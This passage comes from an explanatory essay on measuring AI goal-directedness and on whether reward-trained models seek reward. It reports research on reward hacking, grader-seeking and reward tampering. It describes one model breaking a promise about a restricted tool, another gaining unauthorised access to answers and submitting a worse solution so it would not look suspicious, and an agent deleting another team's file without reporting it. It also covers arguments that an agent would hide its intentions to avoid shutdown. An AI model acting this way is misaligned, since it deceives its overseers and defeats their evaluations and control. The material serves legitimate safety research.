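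Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let u be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts the two moves in the ratio 2 to 0.5, or 80% to 20%. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

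Rescaling u does not change the score, as we should expect, since the absolute size of a utility has no meaning. Multiplying u by −1 doesn't change it either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that running away so consistently is no accident, but they note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. The gauge therefore scores 0 for the water level, however accurate its readings are. But the float valve scores the same as an agent that opens and shuts the valve at the same moments, because the measure depends only on what each does in the situations that come up. They acknowledge that, as a result, a utility function may predict a system's behaviour well in one set of situations only because it is correlated with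 the true goal, and they suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish the two.

If nobody has a candidate utility function, a program can search for the one that fits best. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's behaviour more random, its score fell towards 0, both for the true reward and for the best function the program could find.

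A second test made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because doing well is weaker evidence of pursuit when many policies do well. But the best-fitting function found by the search still scored highly. It rewarded only the nearest goal squares, a narrower goal than the designers had set, and predicted the agent's route better than the true reward did because the agent always headed for those squares.

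The person running the search must decide what the utility function may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score, for the same reason that Dewey's recipe works for the copying program. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They also warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the variable the system is pursuing.

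### Do language models use their full abilities?

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these two explanations. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

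A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in Blocksworld, a simulation in which models stack blocks by typing commands. In one task, the model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so a careful model will measure each block several times and average the results.

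To test how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues had it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that look tallest. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated builder reached 18 cm and the model reached 17 cm, the model's score would be (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

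Three other tasks involved splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model was given the heights and only had to name a good arrangement. In the second, it also had to build the towers while random actions and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. In the third, it had to measure the blocks as well.

Most models did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't, and built poor towers.

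The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests the score reflects something stable about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter.

A low score does not show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that skips measurements might be pursuing speed very consistently. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones, since otherwise its results on the small tasks would understate its abilities. The tests covered models from early 2025 and left out the reasoning models of the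 time, which often invented the simulator's responses. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the much more capable agents that developers have released since.

### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Another approach is to ask a language model which outcomes it prefers and fit a utility function to the answers. *Utility Engineering* did this for 23 models, using 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question described two outcomes and required the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers also asked each question with the options reversed, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

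Models do not always give the same answer, so each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances to fit some of the model's answers, and the researchers then check how well they predict the rest.

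The fit was better for larger models, and circular preferences were rarer, making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

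The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They interpret this as evidence that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions.

These answers are still only reports, because the model names a painting and nothing happens to the painting. A gauge could give the same kind of answer by storing a fixed number for every outcome and, when shown two lettered outcomes, printing the letter of the one with the higher number. Its preferences would be perfectly transitive, and a utility function would fit them almost perfectly, but the gauge would do nothing to bring about the outcomes it rated highly. A good fit therefore shows that a model ranks outcomes consistently, but doesn't show whether it pursues them.

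Even the ranking may depend on how researchers ask for it. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the results of surveys of models' cultural values describe the model or are an artefact of the survey's design. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas can depend on whether the question is "should they?" or "should they not?". It also criticises questions that allow only two answers, because they can make a model appear to endorse something when it might otherwise have abstained. *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which rewording a question without changing its meaning changed the model's response.

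Similar doubts apply to numerical answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reported that a single stable utility function, measured in dollars, could not reproduce the average of models' numerical judgements. These papers study different questions from *Utility Engineering*, so they don't refute its results, but they do suggest that a model can be consistent in one format and inconsistent across several. Averaging over different versions of a question makes the fitted utilities smoother, but it can also hide disagreement between the answers to those versions.

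### From stated preferences to effort

If a model pursues the outcomes it picks when asked to choose, it should work to bring them about when it gets the chance. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on topics such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out for testing, so the models' stated preferences were consistent within this format.

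Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promise.

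The judges preferred the entry written for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Other changes to the prompt did make a difference:

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
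| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

A utility maximiser might also write equally well for both outcomes, because if effort has no downside, it should do its best for any outcome that is better than nothing. But the models were not already doing their best, because in the test of urging, where both versions of the prompt promised money for a children's hospital, they wrote better when the prompt also told them to try hard. They wrote worse for harmful outcomes, which shows that they did respond to what the sponsor would fund, at least where developers had probably trained them to refuse.

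The judges' preferences may partly reflect style, since urging also made the entries longer and their vocabulary less common. The experiment also covers only short pieces of writing, and a model working as an agent for days might behave differently. Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that a consistent ranking can exist without motivating anything. The ranking is like the gauge's number, which the program can print on request but which doesn't affect anything else the program does.

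### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Each of these methods requires somebody to choose a list of goals, a set of variables or a way of measuring ability. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They call the necessary choices a reference frame and divide them into four parts:

- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. A person holding a stick may or may not include the stick.
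- A way to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not.
- A principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C.
- A standard for what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive by one standard and not by another.

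Abel and colleagues conclude that a system is an agent only relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of this conclusion. Their algorithm will label the mouse's position as the mouse's goal if an experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples target MacDermott and colleagues' proposed measure. If there is no cheese on the grid, a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every move is equally good. The measure is 0 in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard think all behaviour is then equally goal-directed,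 but a better reading is that the mouse's moves provide no evidence either way. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

The objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or anything yellow. These goals would produce the same behaviour until an experimenter offers the mouse white cheese or a yellow block. Each experiment can rule out some descriptions, but others will always fit everything the mouse has done so far.

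Other agents add a further difficulty. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, so its goal is hard to infer without knowing what it believes about the other mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations needed to work this out grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside the system may not solve these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its weights. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that very different weights can implement the same goal, though they allow that the programs may have been the wrong kind to detect the difference. The experiment also used only weights, whereas *Utility Engineering* read fitted utilities from a model's activity while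 it processed each outcome.

The designers of these measures don't claim that the measures are independent of the observer. Orseau and colleagues subtitled their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency" and call their probabilities subjective. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness towards a stated utility function over stated variables. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame can measure it and get the same answer. Similarly, once we have chosen the water level as the candidate goal, it is a matter of fact whether the tank agent changes its commands after somebody reverses the wiring.

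The answer can also depend on the frame. Under the causal definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent, but a thermostat together with its designers is. The first answer implies that the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room if someone swaps the heater for a cooler. The second implies that the manufacturer would have made a different thermostat if it had known about the swap. Both can be true, and which one matters depends on whether we are worried about the device or the process that produces it.

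Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to put AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watch what the systems do. Researchers would then not have to define a goal in advance, but they would still have to choose which situations to simulate and which effects to record. If the float valve's pipe never cracks in the simulation, they will not be able to tell the valve from an agent.

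## Does a system trained on a reward try to maximise that reward?

Most current AI agents learn partly by reinforcement learning, so reward is an obvious candidate for the quantity they pursue. The training procedure favours behaviour that earns higher rewards, and engineers often describe this as training an agent "to maximise reward". Whether the trained system also tries to raise its reward is a separate question, on which researchers disagree.

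### One training update

Take the water tank again, but let the program that controls the valve learn from experience instead of calculating utilities. It has one adjustable number, or parameter, θ (theta), and it opens the valve with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5. Each day the program opens the valve or waits. An hour later, a separate training program checks the tank, sets the reward to 1 if it is full and 0 if it is not, and adjusts θ. In REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* applies to language models, the adjustment is

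new θ = old θ + step size × (reward − baseline) × slope

The baseline is a running average of recent rewards. The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ. Here it is 1 − p for opening the valve and −p for waiting.

Suppose the program opens the valve and the tank fills. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1, θ rises by (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of opening the valve next time rises to 0.56. If the mains pressure had failed and left the tank half empty, θ would have fallen by 0.25 and the probability would have fallen to 0.44. Opening the valve fills the tank far more often than waiting does, so over many days the probability climbs towards 1.

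The reward appears only in the training program's formula. The valve program never receives it as an input and, with only one parameter, cannot represent it. If an engineer adds 1,000 to every reward and to the baseline, training makes the same changes. If the engineer then switches off the training program, nothing calculates a reward any more, but the valve program still opens the valve. *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar point about any agent that stops learning when its developers release it. Such an agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from the results, whereas people do both at once.

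AIXI is different because Hutter wrote the reward into the formula that selects its actions. A large language model is an intermediate case. The same kind of update changes billions of parameters, which are enough to represent reward, and the data used to train the model before reinforcement learning probably included text about the method. The update can turn such a model into a reward-seeker but does not have to.

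### What training cannot tell apart

Imagine three larger programs that have all learned to open the valve. One does so out of habit whenever the tank is low. Another predicts that the tank will fill and pursues a full tank. The last predicts that the training program will record a 1, and pursues that. They behave identically throughout training, so they earn the same rewards and the training program has no reason to favour any of them. They come apart only when something changes:

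| Situation | Habit | Pursues a full tank | Pursues reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Opens the valve | Opens the valve | Opens the valve |
| Opening the valve would now drain the tank | Opens the valve | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut |
| The program can write to the memory that holds the reward | Opens the valve | Opens the valve | Writes a 1 |

The term "reward hacking" doesn't capture these differences, because it describes how a model gets a high score, not why. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model could do this from a narrow habit, without considering how its work is scored. Conversely, a model that pursues reward may behave very well if it expects good behaviour to get the most reward.

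### The case against reward as the goal

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, has argued that reward is not the optimisation target, a claim that *Two notions of a goal* discusses. He argues that a reward updates a program by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If the program opened the valve because of computations about water, the update strengthens those computations. It can strengthen a tendency to seek reward only if computations about reward were already influencing the program's actions.

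Selecting for high reward need not eventually produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for systems that seek anything that always accompanies the reward, such as a full tank or a wet pipe. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care more about food, friends and their children than about their number of descendants.

A program that already aims to fill the tank has a reason not to tamper with its reward, just as a realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function. If the program wrote false rewards into memory during training, the updates would strengthen that habit and weaken its tendency to fill the tank.

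In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered what happens if training produces a system with an objective of its own. Designers then have to choose a reward that captures what they want and also make sure that the system's objective matches that reward. Hubinger and colleagues called this second task inner alignment. They worried most about a system that understands it is in training and earns high rewards to stop training from changing its own, quite different objective. Such a system would pursue reward only as a means of protecting that objective, and it could stop once reward no longer served that purpose.

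### The case for tampering

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable agent that really tries to maximise its reward would seize control of the reward. In this account, a trained agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, even if it receives none after its release. A simple agent only associates reward with completing requests, but one that understands computers can see that every past success ended with a high value in a particular memory location. Writing that value directly would give it the highest reward at every step, whether or not it completed any requests.

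The people running the agent would stop the tampering if they noticed it. The agent therefore has a reason to hide its intentions until it can prevent them from switching it off, and to secure its supply of electricity and spare parts. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne that, under what they call mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-run reward tampers. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, which used the delusion box, is a simpler example.

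Most of this follows if the agent is already motivated by reward, but Turner argues that training need not give it that motivation. The theorem identifies the best policy, not the one that training will find, so it doesn't settle the question either. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent would probably have no chance to tamper during training, so it would have to work out that an action it had never tried would increase its reward. They think this would be the correct way to generalise from its experience. But "fill the tank" and "put a 1 in memory" fit that experience equally well, and tampering is the correct conclusion only if the agent's goal was the second.

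Their main analogy has the same weakness. A trainer rewards a bear cub with fish for doing tricks, and the cub grows into a grizzly that simply takes the fish. But the bear wanted fish before its training began, whereas a new neural network has no interest in a memory location.

The disagreement is narrower for language models. Before reinforcement learning starts, they learn from human writing that includes descriptions of graders, tests and AI systems that chase rewards. They may therefore already have computations about what a grader will reward, which reinforcement learning could strengthen. Whether this happens in practice needs to be tested by experiment.

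### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described the best-known experiment on learned goals. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still went to the end.

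Nothing was wrong with the reward. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, because the system's behaviour fits the intended goal in training but a different goal afterwards. The agents were not pursuing the coin. They were also not pursuing reward with a correct idea of how to earn it, because that would have led them to the coin too.

The result doesn't show whether the agents had a goal at all. Bengio and colleagues describe them as having learned the goal "go to the end of the level", which would mean they were pursuing something correlated with reward. Højmark and colleagues describe them as having learned to run rightward, which would be a habit. Testing the agents on a level that ended on the left would show which description fits.

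### Models that influence their own reward

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models that learned to exploit easy loopholes would later tamper with their reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that the models could game, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* reports that such training can generalise to reward tampering. Bengio and colleagues describe the finding more cautiously, as evidence of weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios.

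Tampering was rare in that experiment, which counts against the idea that reward had become the models' main goal. In the few cases that did occur, the model may have edited its reward code because it was trying to get a higher reward, or it may have been repeating a pattern from its earlier tasks, in which changing a file was the way to succeed.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* made tampering much easier by letting a model's opinion of its own work set its reward. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

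| Version | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The Honest and Selfgrade versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the grade's effect.

A short proof in the paper shows that always awarding a 1 earns more Selfgrade reward than grading honestly. Grades run from 0 to 1. If honest grading earns r on average, and r is less than 1, then grading honestly for a single round earns at least 1 − r less than always awarding a 1. A model whose summaries deserve 0.2 would lose at least 0.8 each time it graded one honestly.

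The models' grades rose as the proof predicts. When Llama graded its own summaries under Selfgrade, its reward soon approached 1, while the external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control version. The gap between the average grade and the average external score reached about 0.92 for summaries, but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where a right answer is easier to recognise.

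In the Honest version, where a high grade earned nothing, the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so tying the grade to the reward accounted for only about 0.37 of the inflation. On arithmetic and film reviews, the honest graders showed almost no inflation and sometimes underrated themselves. Models that inflated their grades did not always give up on the task. Mistral, for example, overrated its arithmetic answers but still got about 75% of them right.

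A learned habit is enough to explain all of this. Under Selfgrade, each time the model gives a high grade, the update makes high grades more likely, whether or not the model represents what grades are for. The quality of an answer doesn't affect the reward, so the update doesn't favour good answers. The researchers could have tested whether the models were pursuing reward by telling a trained model that low grades now brought more reward and checking whether it began to grade itself lower. The experiment does establish that a model trained on a reward it controls learns to inflate its grades, which is a good reason for developers to keep the reward out of the model's control.

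### A satisfaction signal with a ceiling

A self-grading model could earn the most reward by giving itself a 1. *Satisfied, Not Solving* studied a case in which the exploit earns less reward than completing the task. Its agents must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Reaching the goal quickly earns a reward close to 1.

Each agent also has three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time, up to a maximum of 1. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of their squares, which is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 at the start. On every step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the fall in its drive. If we ignore discounting, these extra rewards add up to

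(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − final D

where D₀ is the drive at the start. The total can never exceed 0.75, however the agent behaves. The paper proves that discounting does not raise this limit.

The experimenter then turned one of the agent's seven actions, which normally does nothing, into a button that resets every need to zero. Pressing it collects the full 0.75 at once, and further presses can relieve only the small needs that have grown since. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. In one of the tested settings, an agent that presses once and then takes the shortest route to the goal earns at least 1.48 on all 200 sampled layouts. To maximise the reward, the agent has to press once or twice and then solve the task.

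The trained agents did not do this. With the button, only 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, which also involved a key and a locked door, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the button and 20 of 20 without it. Each run trained an agent for 2 million steps using PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The agents' button presses mostly reflect a failure to learn, rather than pursuit of reward or much of a habit. Their choices stayed close to random, and an agent that picks among seven actions at random will press the button about once every seven steps. The satisfaction signal still did harm. In one comparison, 11 of 20 runs solved the task without the signal, but only 1 of 20 did with a signal that the agent could top up. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run solved the task.

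Some agents that had no button learned a habit of dropping the key and picking it up again when their needs grew quickly. Each pick-up relieved one need, but the other two rose to the maximum, and the agents lost more reward than they gained. Agents from nine of these runs averaged a total reward of −0.94, and this routine did not beat the best solution on any of the 200 layouts. The agents had learned to repeat an action that training had rewarded, even though repeating it gave them a low total.

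### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these experiments varied what the trained system believed about its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full study from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, varied those beliefs. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

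The simplest test is to state the grader's preference in a prompt. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But models can recognise such tests. GPT-5.5 recognised one in which the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, and it wrote the code the user wanted. A model that does this might be loyal to users, or it might have concluded that the real grader rewards loyalty.

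Højmark and colleagues therefore put the beliefs into the model through further training. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if some claim about the grader were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

Changing one belief was not enough. If a model learns that graders like a certain coding style, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers had to set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy to believe the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

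rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers built three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

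Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped the two.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
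|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early snapshot and by nearly 70 for the late one. Neither a habit of breaking promises nor an overriding commitment to completing tasks can explain this, because the late snapshot usually kept its word when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is the strongest evidence for reward-seeking among these results.

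The model still falls short of the agent that Bengio and colleagues describe, because it pursued a grader's approval by doing what it predicted the grader would like, not by trying to overwrite a number. The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The results come mainly from coding tasks and from snapshots that OpenAI had not yet given any safety training, so they are stronger evidence about what reinforcement learning can do to a model than about the models people use.

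### From cheating to reward-seeking

Training a model to cheat seems to make it more of a reward-seeker. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests. On one coding style, this version's bias towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, and its bias changed far less.

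Højmark and colleagues also cite a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that models that learn to cheat in training can also misbehave in unrelated situations. This suggests that the models had learned something broader than a single trick, but it doesn't show whether that was a desire for reward or a general readiness to break rules. One interpretation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as something separate from doing the task. A partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, which brings the instructions closer to the behaviour that is rewarded.

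A model may consider its grader without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. However, a model can know about its grader without making the grader's approval its goal.

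One incident suggests that some models do not simply take the highest score available. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model with a fixed habit of copying answers would have submitted the correct ones. The Mythos model might have been protecting its longer-term rewards, or simply trying to avoid getting caught.

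### Copying a cheat

Agents working in groups can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

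Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, whereas an agent that cheated only to get its work accepted should avoid a method that had just failed. The label made some difference, since nearly all agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted. Imitation therefore explains much of the behaviour, and pursuit of acceptance perhaps explains the rest. The effect also carried over to new problems: with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

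### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table combines a rate from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

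| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and two models from the same developer differ by a factor of eight. Training on rewards therefore does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

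The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a less encouraging result earlier in 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tasks, models must find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected the cause was how developers train and align them.

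Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was unremarkable on AISI's tasks, but the evaluation group METR, using one of its standard set-ups, recorded a higher rate for it than for any other public model.

These rates also combine behaviour with different causes. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. It may have been trying to do what the user asked, with too little regard for anyone else. An agent that rewrites its scorer is more likely to be seeking reward, but both count as cheating.

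Knowing why a model cheats helps predict what it will do elsewhere. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such a model is also a worry when the stakes are higher. That view is more likely to be right if the model cheats to get its grader's approval than if it has learned one bad trick, which may never come up again.

A low rate is just as ambiguous. The late o3 snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but broke it in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded only finishing the task. A benchmark that tested only the first condition would have rated the snapshot as fairly trustworthy.

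## Can a powerful system be built that only reports?

A model can tamper with its scorer or delete another team's files only if something carries out the commands it writes. A tool AI would work out answers or plans and display them, and people would decide whether to act on them. If developers could make such a system very capable, it might help cure diseases without having a reason to stop people from switching it off.

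### The case for tool AI

Karnofsky's model for a system that only reports was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. In a 2012 essay, which Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky accepts that one could fit a utility function to the program, "as to any set of actions", but denies that any single quantity determines its behaviour.

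Such a program can still make mistakes, such as misinterpreting a question and ranking a bad route first. But Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to mislead the driver deliberately, because it isn't designed to get the driver to follow its advice. An advanced AI of this kind might help researchers work out how to make agents safe.

Karnofsky did not think a powerful system that only reports would be safe in everyone's hands. The emails in Karnofsky and Tallinn call it "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. On this view, the program has no goals of its own, and the danger comes from the goals of its users.

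### Turning a tool into an agent

Tallinn's objection was that a short "master" program could turn a reporting system, or oracle, into an agent. In one example, it works like this:

```
repeat:
    ask the oracle which packet of data, sent to the internet,
        would do most to lower the oxygen in the atmosphere
    send that packet
    give the oracle any new data that comes back
```

Neither the oracle nor the master program is dangerous alone. The oracle answers questions about packets as it would any others, and the master program cannot predict anything. Together they choose actions based on how those actions would affect the atmosphere, as a utility maximiser would. Tallinn considered reporting systems inherently unstable because one person or one bug could connect them to such a program.

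Karnofsky replied that people would be reluctant to let such a system act on its own. Google Maps does not drive a car unless somebody connects the two, and he thought doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He expected developers to wait until they were very confident that it was safe. He thought even a greedy owner would prefer to read the plans and carry them out personally, since a machine acting alone might get out of control.

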